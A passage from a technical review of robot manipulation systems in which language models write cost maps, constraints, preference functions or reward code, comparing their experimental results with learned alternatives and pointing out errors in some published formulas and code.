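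Three further maps, which are not part of the cost, set the hand's speed, its orientation and whether the gripper is open. The planner finds the path first and then looks up the speed for each point along it, so it never weighs a request to slow down near the vase against anything else, and it never takes a longer path in order to move faster. The planner also plans only the hand's motion, so the elbow can pass through the avoided region.

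The robot replans five times a second without calling GPT-4. The code stays the same throughout a step of the task, but the program reruns it on the latest camera data, so if someone moves the vase, the region the robot avoids moves too. Users can also state preferences in ordinary language. When a user told the robot "I am left-handed" while it was setting a table, it moved the fork from the right of the bowl to the left.

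### The learned cost map

The learned map in the comparison comes from a variant of the network in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022). In the original system, a user watches the robot and gives a correction as text, such as "go slower" or an instruction to stay away from the bleach bottle. The network takes the sentence, an image of the scene from above and the position of the robot's hand, and produces two flat maps, one with costs for positions and one for speeds. CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions, encodes the sentence and the scene and is not trained further. The trainable part is a U-Net, which compresses an image into a summary and then expands the summary into a new image.

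The planner adds the new map to its existing costs, but corrections differ in how long they should last. "Go slower" is a lasting preference, while "go to the left of the bottle" may only be a way round an obstacle. The network therefore also produces a mask. If the mask covers the whole map, the planner keeps the correction as a permanent extra cost. If the mask marks a path, the planner switches off the original goal, follows the path almost to its end, and then restores the goal.

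Sharma and colleagues trained the network on 100 simulated scenes. Each contained two of four objects: a box of crackers, a bleach bottle, a can of spam and a bottle of mustard. For instructions about where to go, the training examples were trajectories, and the cost of each point was the distance left to travel along the path. For speed and avoidance, the targets came from written rules. The target map for staying away from an object was a formula in which the cost falls with distance from the object's centre. So for preferences like the one in the vase example, the network learned to reproduce a written rule. It also had to learn to identify and locate the object the sentence meant.

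The corrections worked well in the situation they were designed for. The planner got stuck on the way to the goal in 6.4% of simulated cases. One correction fixed 81% of these failures, and a second raised that to 93%. The network did less well when the sentence was the only description of the goal, succeeding in 69% of the cases that the planner could otherwise solve. Its success rate was 100% for changes of speed and 95% for staying away from an object, but only 45% for going to the left of an object and 20% for going behind one.

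On a real arm, the network handled new wording in 17 of 20 trials, but only 4 of 10 objects that were not in its training data. It recognised cups and a fork but not a banana or a screwdriver. In these tests the planner checked for collisions only with the table and relied on the learned map to keep the arm away from every other object, so an unfamiliar object could lead to both a misunderstood sentence and a collision.

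### The results on the same tasks

Huang and colleagues used a simulated arm and 13 tasks involving coloured blocks, coloured lines and a cabinet with drawers. Each task had a template, such as "push the [block] to the [place]", with gaps filled by attributes such as colours, places and distances. Together the templates produced 2,766 different instructions. "Seen" templates and attributes could appear in GPT-4's prompt or in the network's training data. A third system also used GPT-4, but without maps, and could only call fixed commands such as moving to a position or opening the gripper.

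| Instructions | Attributes | Type of task | Learned map | GPT-4 with fixed commands | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Seen | Handling objects | 21.0% | 41.0% | 64.0% |
| Seen | Seen | Spatial | 53.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% |
| Seen | Unseen | Handling objects | 3.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Seen | Unseen | Spatial | 3.8% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Unseen | Unseen | Handling objects | 0.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% |
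| Unseen | Unseen | Spatial | 0.0% | 25.0% | 76.7% |

On spatial tasks, VoxPoser succeeded in 77.5% of runs with everything familiar and 76.7% with everything new. These averages don't show the effect of unfamiliar instructions because they cover different tasks. The results for individual tasks show that the first covers four tasks and the second three others, with 20 runs of each task. When the first four tasks came with new attributes, VoxPoser's success rate fell to 58.8%. On one of them, moving to a corner of the table while staying on a given side of a block, VoxPoser fell from 95% to 50%, while the learned map fell from 100% to 10%.

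With familiar attributes, the learned map did about as well as VoxPoser at moving the hand around blocks. It reached the correct side of a block in 95% of runs, against 90% for VoxPoser, and was slightly ahead at dropping a block in the right place. With 20 runs per task, each of these leads amounts to one or two runs. Much of VoxPoser's lead on the familiar spatial tasks comes from a single task, pushing a block while keeping it on one side of the table. VoxPoser succeeded at this in half of its runs, and the learned map never did. Without that task, the averages would be about 87% for VoxPoser and 72% for the learned map.

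On new spatial instructions, VoxPoser succeeded in 46 of 60 runs and the learned map in none, so this network almost certainly couldn't handle them. The most likely reason is the difference in training data. VoxPoser uses GPT-4 and an object detector, which had already been trained on huge amounts of text and images. The paper doesn't state how much data its version of the network was trained on, but the original had only 100 scenes and four objects. If no training example involved keeping a set distance from a block, the network had little basis for producing a cost map for that instruction.

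The results from the system with fixed commands give some support to this explanation. That system built no maps but completed 25% of the new spatial tasks, which suggests that most of the ability to handle new instructions came from the language model. Adding maps and a planner raised the success rate to 76.7%. Both systems used GPT-4, so this is good evidence for maps over fixed commands.

The evidence that written maps beat learned ones is weaker, because the comparison changed both the source of knowledge and the form of the cost. A fairer test would train the network on maps for thousands of kinds of instruction, perhaps using GPT-4's own maps as examples. Sharma and colleagues' result of 17 out of 20 on new wording doesn't contradict the zeros in the table, because a new phrasing of a familiar request is much easier to handle than a new kind of request. The comparison also dates from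 2023 and doesn't show how a much larger learned map would perform.

### Which part failed

Huang and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. In simulation, they knew the true object positions and physics, so they could separate errors in perception, the motion model and specification. VoxPoser had the lowest specification error of the three systems.

For the learned map, though, this category includes more than wrong preferences. The network goes directly from an image to a map, with no separate perception module, so its perception errors counted as specification errors. Suppose an instruction mentions the cyan block, and the network draws a perfect region to avoid around the grey one. The breakdown counts this as a specification error, whereas it would count the same confusion by VoxPoser's detector as a perception error. The chart therefore can't show how well the network had learned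 the preferences themselves. It does illustrate a practical advantage of separate modules, since an engineer can replace the detector and see whether the failures stop.

The tests on a real arm compared VoxPoser only with the fixed commands, not with the learned map. In half the trials, the researchers disturbed the robot by pushing the arm, moving objects or undoing its progress, for instance by pulling a drawer open while the robot was closing it.

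| Task, successes out of 10 | Fixed commands | Fixed commands, disturbed | VoxPoser | VoxPoser, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one object, avoid another | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Set the table | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Close a drawer | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Open a bottle | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Sweep up trash | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | 24% | 0% | 88% | 70% |

Most of the errors on the real arm came from perception. The detector was sensitive to how objects lay at the start and was less reliable with object parts such as handles. In practice, this learned detector limited how well the written costs worked.

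A suitable cost also doesn't help much if the robot has a poor model of how things move. In a separate simulation, VoxPoser opened a door in 6.7% of attempts without practice. The robot then practiced, using VoxPoser's trajectories as a starting point, to learn how the door responds to its movements. After about 142 seconds of practice, it succeeded 88.3% of the time. When it explored without those trajectories, it had not finished learning after 12 hours. A later navigation test, described under clearance and speed near people, reuses VoxPoser's maps for a different purpose.

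### Constraints over keypoints and learned affordance maps

A map of hand positions is less suited to describing how two objects should be placed relative to each other, such as a spout over a bowl. ReKep (2024), which shares five researchers with VoxPoser, replaces the grid with keypoints, which are points on objects that the robot tracks as they move. *From Language to Task Maps* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ReKep's constraints as Python cost functions over the positions of these keypoints, which an optimiser then solves. For the full cup, such a function could measure how far the centre of the rim has moved sideways from the centre of the base. The value is zero when the cup is upright and grows as it tilts. VoxPoser would need its orientation map for this, which is not part of its cost.

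The function is useful only if the keypoints are on the right parts of the object. *O3Afford* (Tian, Kang and Kuo, 2025) argues that ReKep's keypoints may miss the parts that matter for the task, and uses a learned affordance map to find them. The network takes a pair of objects, such as a teapot and a bowl, and scores every point on both surfaces from 0 to 1 for its role in the action. For pouring, the spout and the bottom of the bowl should score highly. Training uses just one labelled pair of objects for each action, which is feasible because the network builds on image features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model.

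GPT-4o then writes functions that refer to the high-scoring areas. This one, slightly shortened and corrected, is for inserting one object into another:

```python
def compute_alignment_score(src_aff, tgt_aff, src_pcd, tgt_pcd):
    src = src_aff[0]["centroid"]   # centre of the part to insert
    tgt = tgt_aff[0]["centroid"]   # centre of the opening
    return 10 * np.linalg.norm(src[:2] - tgt[:2])
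```

The function returns ten times the horizontal distance between the two centres, and lower values are better. The index `[:2]` keeps only the two horizontal coordinates, so a slice of toast half a metre above the toaster scores as well as one in the slot, and another function has to lower it.

The published version works out the two centres but then measures the distance between two other variables, which it never defines. Python would stop with an error at that line, so the mistake would be easy to catch. The factor of 10 is easier to miss. In Tian and colleagues' settings for insertion, the alignment term has a weight of 0.3, but because of the factor inside the function, each unit of distance adds 3 to the total. Someone who checked only the list of weights would underestimate how much alignment counts.

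The functions that Tian and colleagues call constraints are penalties in a weighted sum. Even collision avoidance is only a penalty, and it has the smallest weight, 0.1, for hanging, pressing and inserting. The optimiser could therefore produce a pose in which a mug slightly overlaps its rack, if that improved the other terms enough. The sum also covers only the final position of the object in the robot's hand, not the path to it, so it can't include a preference for keeping the teapot away from a laptop on the way to the bowl.

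The experiments covered five tasks with ten trials each. Tian and colleagues compared O3Afford with ReKep and a version of their system that planned only from the objects' shapes.

| Successes out of 50 | Without affordance maps | ReKep | O3Afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two cameras | 8 | 14 | 31 |
| Simulation, four cameras | 16 | 18 | 38 |
| Real arm, two cameras | 10 | 19 | 39 |

The first column matters most because it shows what the system achieves without the learned part. On the real arm, the affordance maps raised successes from 10 to 39. The comparison with ReKep is less conclusive, since its competitors ran it on tasks they had chosen. With fewer cameras, O3Afford lost seven successes and ReKep lost four. Tian and colleagues report that O3Afford's performance dropped least, which is true only as a proportion (18% against 22% for ReKep).

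The remaining failures came from noisy depth readings on dark or shiny objects, important parts the cameras couldn't see, and final positions the arm couldn't reach. Reviewing GPT-4o's code would not reveal any of these problems.

### Choosing a constraint from a list

In two systems from 2026, the language model writes no geometry at all. It chooses from options that engineers have already defined. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RelAfford6D*, apply this to doors, drawers and other objects with joints. Their objection to both value maps and keypoints is that neither states how the parts of an object can move relative to each other. In their system, the language model names the part to move, the part that stays still and the type of joint between them, with help from a database of jointed objects. To open a microwave, it would choose the handle, the body and a hinge. Vision models find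 the position and orientation of both parts, and a fixed formula gives the path of the hand:

$$M(q)=T_A\cdot \mathrm{Rot}(u,q)\cdot T_A^{-1}\,T_P\cdot T_{\text{offset}}$$

- $T_{\text{offset}}$ describes how the hand is holding the handle.
- $T_A^{-1}T_P$ is the position and orientation of the handle as seen from the body of the microwave.
- $\mathrm{Rot}(u,q)$ turns it by an angle q around the hinge u.
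- $T_A$ converts the result back into the coordinates of the room.

Only q can vary, so the hand has to follow an arc. For a drawer, the formula uses a straight movement instead of a rotation. This is a hard constraint in form, because every planned waypoint comes from the formula. But it only describes how a door can move and includes no preference about how the robot should open it. The planner avoids obstacles on the way to the handle, but after that the formula alone determines the path, and it has no term for a vase standing where the door will swing. If the language model chooses a sliding joint for a hinged door, every waypoint will still follow the formula, even though it is the wrong one.

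In simulation, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 74% over ten types of object. RoboMamba, the best of the trained systems they compared, reached 68% and did better on two of the ten types. The trained systems had learned from 10,000 successful trajectories, so this is a more demanding comparison than VoxPoser's. But it doesn't settle how written cost maps compare with learned ones, because RoboMamba predicts positions for the hand and has no cost map. The definition of success was also generous, since a trial counted if the joint moved by at least 0.1 radians (about six degrees) or 10 cm.

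Further tests support modelling the joint. Success fell from 74.4% to 48.5% when the robot tracked only the moving part, and to 65% when the language model did not have the database. On a real arm, RelAfford6D succeeded in 50 of 60 trials on the six tasks it shared with ManipLLM, a trained system that succeeded in 38.

Park and colleagues give the language model a longer list, which contains ten relations, such as aligning two features or keeping an axis in one direction, and a gripper command. Engineers have specified which motions each relation fixes and which it leaves free. An object can move in six independent ways, three by sliding and three by turning. Making one of its edges parallel to a line fixes two of these, and the object can still slide in any direction and turn around that edge. Placing the edge on the line fixes four. The language model may write down a distance or an angle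 only if the user mentioned it.

To test this division of work, Park and colleagues gave 60 instructions to the model gpt-5.6-sol under two conditions. In the first, it only chose the relations and put them in order. In the second, it also had to state what each relation fixes and leaves free. It chose correctly for 41 of the 60 instructions in both conditions, but 19 answers had critical errors in the first condition and 58 did in the second. Of those 58, 16 had wrong choices, 26 had errors in the geometry, 13 included restrictions that the task ruled out, and three timed out.

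The second condition offered more chances to make a mistake, and the scoring compared each answer with a reference rather than running it on a robot, so the numbers don't show how many tasks would have failed. They are still a good reason not to have a language model rewrite the same geometry for every instruction when an engineer can define it once. Brunke and colleagues divided the work in a similar way for their safety filter.

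Unnecessary restrictions can stop a robot from finishing its task. Park and colleagues showed this with a simulated arm that had to lower a nut onto a peg. With the correct relation, the nut typically ended up about 3 mm from its final position. When they also fixed the nut's position along the peg, which the relation leaves free, it stopped about 66 mm short. In a cutting task, an unnecessary restriction likewise raised the error from 5 mm to 76 mm. Both cases are deliberately extreme, because the researchers blocked exactly the direction in which the arm had to move. The alignment stayed within its limits in both tasks, so checking that constraint alone would not have revealed the failure.

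A fixed list doesn't prevent wrong choices, as the 19 errors in the easier condition show. The program rejects badly formed answers, but a well-formed answer can still leave out something the user wanted. When the instruction was just to insert the nut onto the peg, the simulated robot lined up the nut and let go of it at the top. When a longer instruction was to hold the nut, push it straight down and release it only once it was fully seated, the robot did so. The geometry was the same both times, but the short instruction left the language model to choose when to release the nut.

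## Motion preferences as Python functions in a tool handover

Someone who asks a robot arm for a screwdriver usually wants to receive it handle first. A planner that only maximises the chance of a successful handover may grip the handle, because that grip is the least likely to fail, and hold out the metal end. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) lets the user prevent this by adding to her request that the handle should point towards her so that she can grab it comfortably.

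GPT-4 turns the request into a task plan and settings for the controller that moves the arm. For each step in the plan, it also writes a Python function that scores how well the step suits her. A planner then searches for the grip and handover position with the best combined score.

| Part | What it determines | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Task plan | Which steps to take, and in what order | Language model |
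| Q | Probability that a step will succeed | Learned from practice |
| Prediction of the next state | Where objects will be after a step | Learned from practice |
| F | How well a step suits the user, from 0 to 1 | Python code from the language model |
| Controller settings | Speed and reaction to contact | Language model's choice among engineers' presets |

In the experiments, the language model received a finished task plan and finished controller settings, so the results concern only the Python functions.

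The controller follows industrial standards, which are covered under fixed safety limits, and has three modes. It can stop the arm before any contact with a person, allow contact at low speed, or keep contact forces low. Often, either the controller or a function can handle the same preference. If the user doesn't want the tip of the screwdriver to hit her, the language model could choose the stopping mode or write a function that gives a low score to pointing the tip at her. But the functions use only the positions of objects before and after a step, so they can't check where the tip points during the movement.

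### The learned estimate of feasibility

*STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) developed the estimate Q. The robot has four skills: picking up an object, placing it, and pulling or pushing it with a hook. Each skill has a few adjustable numbers that set details such as where the hand grips the object and at what angle. A reinforcement-learning program tries different numbers and learns to predict each choice's probability of success.

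Q is therefore an affordance in SayCan's sense, but SayCan only checks whether the next skill is feasible now, which can make later steps fail. For example, a robot may have to pull a block closer with a hook before it can pick the block up. If it grips the hook in the wrong place, it can pick up the hook but can't reach the block with it. STAP predicts the state after each step and multiplies the Q values of all the steps, so a bad grip on the hook lowers the whole plan's score.

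Agia and colleagues explain in a footnote why they multiply the Q values instead of adding them. If nine steps of a ten-step plan are certain to succeed and one is certain to fail, the plan's Q values add up to 9. The sum is the same for a ten-step plan in which each step has a 0.9 chance of success. The products are 0 and about 0.35, which are the chances of completing each plan if the estimates are right.

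In tests on two of the simpler tasks, planning with this product succeeded almost as often as running a full simulation of every candidate plan, and took about a ten-thousandth of the time. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) then added a language model to propose the sequence of skills. On six simulated tasks with ten runs each, its planner succeeded in 82% of runs, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. On the two tasks where the instruction spelled out the steps, a version of SayCan with the same skills completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished at most 20% of the runs. It could make progress one step at a time, but its early choices often made a later step impossible.

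A learned Q can be badly wrong in situations unlike those in its training. For example, Lin and colleagues note that it can accidentally give a high value to placing a dish on a table when the robot isn't holding one. They train several copies of Q and reject a step if the copies disagree too much. Their system also needs to know all the relevant objects and their positions before it starts. Agia (2026) repeats this limitation in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* and describes planning with more advanced learned policies, such as VLAs, as an open problem.

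### A preference as a Python function

Text2Motion has no way to prefer one successful grip over another, except by its chance of success. Text2Interaction adds F for this purpose. The language model writes F from building blocks that engineers have supplied:

- Functions that look up an object's position and orientation, now or in the predicted next state.
- Measurements, such as the distance between two objects, the angle between them, or how closely an object points in a given direction.
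- Three ways to convert a measurement into a score between 0 and 1: a threshold, a straight line between two limits, and a smooth S-shaped curve.
- AND and OR, which combine scores.

A function for placing an object to the left of a blue box looks roughly like this, adapted from an example in the paper:

```python
def left_of_blue_box(state, action):
    box = get_pose(state, "blue_box")
    after = transition_fn(state, action)    # predicted next state
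    placed = get_pose(after, "object")
    d = position_diff_along_direction(placed, box, [0, 1, 0])
    return linear_probability(d, 0.0, 0.1)  # limits in metres
```

The score is 0 if the object isn't to the left of the box, 0.5 if it is 5 cm to the left, and 1 at 10 cm or more. The direction `[0, 1, 0]` means only the sideways distance counts, so an object 10 cm to the left and half a metre behind the box also scores 1.

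Thumm and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that the user will be satisfied, which lets them multiply F by Q, but nobody measured this probability. Most people would probably agree that an object 5 cm to the left of a box is to the left of it, yet the function implies that only half of them would be satisfied. The code sets the limits at 0 and 10 cm, and different limits would change the trade-off between the user's preference and the chance of success.

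### AND, OR and a condition stated twice

The two operators use these formulas:

$$p_1\;\mathrm{AND}\;p_2 = p_1\times p_2\qquad\qquad p_1\;\mathrm{OR}\;p_2 = 1-(1-p_1)\times(1-p_2)$$

The OR formula, simplified here from a longer sum in the paper, is 1 minus the chance that neither condition holds. Both formulas are correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that knowing whether one holds gives no information about the other. With scores of 0.7 and 0.8, AND gives 0.56 and OR gives 0.94.

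Now suppose both conditions are the same. If a grip scores 0.7 for "the handle points towards the user", combining that condition with itself gives 0.49 with AND and 0.91 with OR, when both should give 0.7. This could easily happen with the request in the study, which asks for the handle to point towards the user and for her to be able to grab it comfortably. A language model might reasonably write two conditions that both measure the handle's angle.

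Squaring F doesn't change which grip has the highest F, but it can change which plan the planner picks when F is multiplied by Q. Take a secure grip with Q = 0.9 and F = 0.6, and a riskier one with Q = 0.6 and F = 0.8. The products are 0.54 and 0.48, so the planner picks the secure grip. If the condition appears twice, the products become 0.32 and 0.38, and the planner picks the grip with a 40% chance of failure, even though the user only described the same wish in two ways and didn't ask for more emphasis on the handle.

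### Multiplying instead of adding

For a plan with H steps, the planner maximises

$$F_1Q_1\times F_2Q_2\times\cdots\times F_HQ_H$$

where F and Q for each step depend on the predicted state before that step and on the step's adjustable numbers. The planner samples many possible values of these numbers, keeps the ones with the best scores, samples again near those, and repeats.

Many other systems treat a preference as an extra reward and add it to the reward for completing the task. The choice matters for plans such as these two:

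| Plan | Q | F | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain to succeed, awkward for the user | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| B: riskier, better for the user | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

Adding the scores ranks plan A first, while multiplying them ranks plan B first. If the scores are probabilities, the product, unlike the sum, is the chance that the handover succeeds and the user is happy with how the robot did it.

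Even so, the product does not always match what the user wants, because a successful but awkward handover adds no more to it than a failure does. Suppose she values an awkward handover at a fraction v of a good one, and a failed handover at nothing. Plan A is then worth 0.3 + 0.7v, and plan B 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4v), or 0.36 + 0.24v. Plan A is better whenever v is above about 0.13. Someone on a ladder who needs a screwdriver would probably rather turn it around in her hand than accept a 40% chance of not getting it.

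Thumm and colleagues are only partly right that multiplying avoids the manual balancing of weights that a sum requires. Maximising a product gives the same result as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors, so the formula is equivalent to a weighted sum with every weight set to 1. The limits inside F also act partly as weights. In the blue-box example, placing the object 10 cm or 20 cm to the left gives the same score of 1, so the planner won't accept any extra risk to move it further. If the upper limit were 20 cm, the scores would be 0.5 and 1, and the planner would let the chance of success fall by up to half to gain the extra 10 cm.

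The product has a clearer advantage when a score is zero. A single zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other scores are, but it lowers a sum by only one point. A threshold function therefore works as a hard constraint on the predicted result of a step. The S-shaped curve never reaches zero, so it always acts as a penalty. The language model's choice between the two determines whether the user's wish is a strict condition or a preference the planner can trade off against other scores, and the user may not notice which one she got.

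If the planner finds no plan with a score above zero, Text2Interaction falls back on a search that Lin and colleagues developed. The language model suggests several possible next steps, and the planner multiplies F and Q for each step by the language model's estimate of how appropriate the step is. It commits to the step with the highest product, then tries again to plan the rest. Any score above zero avoids this fallback, so a plan with a score of 0.01 can still go ahead if the planner finds nothing better.

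### The handover study

Thumm and colleagues tested the system with 18 people, 16 of whom had experience with robotics. A Franka Research 3 arm picked up a screwdriver from a desk and handed it over.

Participants first chose beginner, intermediate or expert controller settings. The beginner settings limited the joints to 0.25 radians per second and the expert settings to 2.0. Half of the participants chose intermediate and half chose expert. They then worked with Text2Motion, which accounted only for the chance of success, and with Text2Interaction using the preset request for the handle. Finally, they gave the robot their own instructions.

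| Finding | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Preferred Text2Interaction with the preset request to the baseline | 94% (17 of 18) |
| Agreed that it took their preferences into account | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Found it easy to communicate their preferences | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Preferred the result of their own instruction to the preset one | 67% (12 of 18) |

Participants also rated the preset version as more intelligent, cooperative, trustworthy and comfortable than the baseline, and all of these differences were statistically significant.

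The 94% result shows that people like to receive a screwdriver handle first, and that the generated function achieved this. It doesn't show that generated code is a good way to express the preference, because the baseline had no motion preferences. The same rule, written by hand by an engineer or learned from people's comparisons of handovers, might have done equally well against this baseline.

The result for personal instructions comes closer to testing what the language model adds, since nobody could have written those functions in advance, but it is also weaker. If the other six participants preferred the preset version, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. Personal instructions also always came last, when participants had the most practice with the robot.

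*Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), a later study, used a more demanding baseline. It compared two ways of presenting an object to a person, using the same grasp detection and motion planning for both. The new method produced 16 perfect handovers out of 60, and the older one produced 6. But only 8 of the 12 participants preferred the new method overall, which was not statistically significant. So a clear improvement in how the robot presents an object doesn't necessarily produce a clear user preference, at least in a study of this size.

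*QuickLAP* (2025) comes closer to the missing comparison between language and learning from corrections. Participants taught a robot with words, physical corrections, or both. They ranked the combination above language alone (p = .048) and physical corrections alone (p = .022), and it also produced more accurate results than either. However, they did not find it easier to give both kinds of input. These results suggest that words and corrections provide partly different information, and that a system accepting only one would miss some of it.

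### Scoring the functions against hand-written ones

The second experiment tested the Python functions on 15 simulated tasks that involved rearranging objects. For each task, the researchers wrote their own preference functions, which served as the correct answers. The language model wrote functions for each task three times. Each time, its prompt contained three worked examples drawn at random from the other 14 tasks. This gave 45 trials, and the researchers ran each from 100 random starting positions.

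All 45 trials produced functions that ran without errors. The resulting plans succeeded about as often as those of two baselines, or more often, and scored significantly higher on the hand-written functions. One baseline was Text2Motion, which again had no motion preferences, and the other added F and Q instead of multiplying them.

The comparison with adding is more informative because adding changes how the planner combines the scores. However, this baseline gave F and Q equal weight. In the example with plans A and B, a weight above 1.33 on F would make the sum choose plan B as well. The experiment therefore shows that the product did better than an untuned sum. That may be the relevant comparison for many household requests, since nobody will tune a weight each time someone asks for a tool.

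The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted each instruction. A high score means that the language model's interpretation matched theirs, but the person giving the instruction might have meant something else.

### Vague and unfamiliar requests

Text2Interaction performed worst on vague preferences, such as a request to place an object as far left on the table as possible. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of interpreting the instruction. The format of F probably makes it worse, because the function has to reach its maximum somewhere and "as far as possible" gives no distance at which the user is fully satisfied. If the language model sets the upper limit at 30 cm, every position beyond 30 cm scores 1, so the planner can't raise the score by moving the object to the edge of the table.

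Vague preferences are also hard to test. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a simulated benchmark, includes 37 individual preferences, 8 of them about motion, but leaves out open-ended ones that a program can't score. A system could therefore do well on the benchmark and still handle vague requests badly.

Unfamiliar requests cause a different problem. With the screwdriver handover as an example in its prompt, the language model wrote reasonable functions for handing over an ice cream but failed on a request to fold a piece of paper into a square. In such cases, it tends to invent a function instead of returning an empty one, and the planner treats the invented score like any other. Lin and colleagues could detect an unreliable Q by comparing several copies of it, but Text2Interaction has no similar check for F. Thumm and colleagues suggest detecting requests that differ too much from the examples, or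 training a language model on a large set of preferences.

Each query took about 29 ± 9 seconds on average. That is a long wait for a tool, although the robot can reuse the function for the next handover. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulation benchmark for handovers, tested four methods. The slowest, which also takes language into account, took 2.47 seconds to plan. The language model in Text2Interaction dates from January 2024, so current models might be faster and make fewer of these mistakes.

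### Editing the path and explaining the code

A user who doesn't read Python can't check whether F matches her request, so *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to explain the generated code in ordinary language.

In OVITA, the language model writes a program that directly changes the waypoints and speeds of an existing trajectory. For a request to move closer to a cassette at constant speed, the program shifts the points towards the cassette and sets all the speeds to the same value. It doesn't produce a score for a planner to weigh against other goals. Editing the trajectory directly makes exact requests easy, such as moving 0.2 units to the left or adding a spiral in the middle of the path, but the program doesn't search for a better path if the edited one is awkward.

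An optional module then adjusts the edited path by minimising

$$\lambda_{\text{dev}}\lVert x-x_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{smooth}}\lVert D_1x\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ contains the positions and speeds at all waypoints, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the version from the language model, and $D_1x$ contains the changes from one waypoint to the next. The first term keeps the path close to what the user asked for, and the second makes it smoother. Limits on speed, working area and distance from obstacles are hard constraints.

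The obstacle rule in the paper appears to contain an error. It treats each obstacle as a sphere of radius R and requires the squared distance from its centre to be at least R² + δ², where δ is the safety margin. With a radius of 20 cm and a margin of 5 cm, the robot has to stay only 20.6 cm from the centre, a clearance of 0.6 cm. A clearance of 5 cm would require (R + δ)². The explanations for users wouldn't reveal this, because they cover the language model's code and not the engineers' module.

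A plot of the old and new paths can reveal errors in the generated code. When a user asked a robot to drive very close to a French bulldog, the first program moved the end of the path to within a few hundredths of a unit of the dog. The user saw this in the plot, which appeared next to an explanation and a list of the main parameters. She replied that the goal should stay where it was, and the next program moved only the points between the start and the goal.

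Maurya and colleagues tested OVITA on 230 trajectories with three language models, which gave 690 evaluations. Half of the 30 participants were robotics experts. One participant could refine each trajectory with feedback, and a different participant then rated it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success rate | 81.4% |
| Programs that ran without errors | 92.9% |
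| Usefulness of the explanations | 4.1 out of 5 |
| Average time per request | 12.3 seconds |

Feedback raised the success rate for all three language models. The explanations were popular, but the study didn't test whether they helped people understand the code correctly or notice more errors. The second language model could also describe what the code was supposed to do and miss a mistake in it. Since the raters saw the explanations while they judged the trajectories, a convincing explanation may have led some of them to give higher ratings.

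Unlike the handover study, this one included a learned method for comparison, LaTTe, a neural network that takes a trajectory and a sentence and produces a new trajectory. OVITA did significantly better, both on instructions from LaTTe's own dataset and on more complex ones that Maurya and colleagues added. The result on LaTTe's own instructions is stronger evidence for generated code, because LaTTe's dataset contains only single instructions with a fixed vocabulary, so the complex ones favoured OVITA. LaTTe was faster, at 3.2 seconds. Because LaTTe learned to edit trajectories rather than score them, the study doesn't show how a generated preference function would compare with a learned cost function.

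OVITA also had difficulty with vague wording, such as "very" or "relatively slower". In these cases the plot may help more than the explanation, because a user who can't say how much slower the robot should move can still see whether the new speed looks right.

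## Reward code for simulation and predictive control

The systems for handing over tools and editing paths start from existing skills or trajectories. A language model can also write the objective for a movement that nobody has programmed, and an optimiser then finds the movement. Some of these systems use an MPC planner as the optimiser, and others use reinforcement learning.

### From a sentence to a reward

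Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, combined GPT-4 with MPC to control a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. Suppose a user tells the four-legged robot to stand up on its back feet. The system works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 describes the motion in words by filling in a template for this type of robot, which leaves blanks for choices and numbers.
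2. A second prompt asks GPT-4 to turn the description into code. The prompt lists the functions that the code may call, gives one example answer and states some rules.
3. The MPC planner searches for the actions with the highest reward.

The code sets the targets and weights in this formula:

$$R=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

- $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $a$ is the action.
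- $r_i$ is the gap between what the robot is doing and the target $\psi_i$, such as its body height minus the height it should reach.
- $n_i$ turns the gap into a size that is never negative.
- $w_i$ is the weight.

If the body is 20 cm too low and the weight is 10, this term lowers the reward by 2. Engineers wrote the terms, and GPT-4 only chooses which to use and with what numbers. All the terms are penalties rather than hard constraints.

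GPT-4 made more mistakes without the description in words. Without it, when Yu and colleagues asked for code to open a drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. That reward matches the user's goal, but an MPC planner plans only a short way ahead. If the hand starts far from the drawer, probably none of the actions the planner considers would move the drawer, so they would all score the same.

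Yu and colleagues compared their system with Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a program that calls existing movement commands. The 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the hand, included facing the sunrise, spinning with two paws in the air, turning on a tap and lifting two objects at once. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten pieces of code, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The reward-based system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, while Code as Policies reliably handled 50%.

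The result depends partly on which commands the engineers supplied. The four-legged robot had only three commands, for facing a direction, walking and setting joint angles, and a longer list would probably have helped Code as Policies. But engineers also had to supply the reward terms, and the experiment is good evidence that a short list of reward terms covers more movements than a short list of commands, because the planner works out the joint movements itself.

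Users could also correct the motion as they watched it, and they taught the simulated robot to moonwalk with only four instructions. But a request such as "walk gracefully" is hard to word in a way that produces suitable numbers, and the system didn't support rewards that change over time. The planner's movements were too fast and complex for a real arm, so Yu and colleagues added a term that rewards steady movement, and then demonstrated pushing and grasping.

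### Eureka's loop

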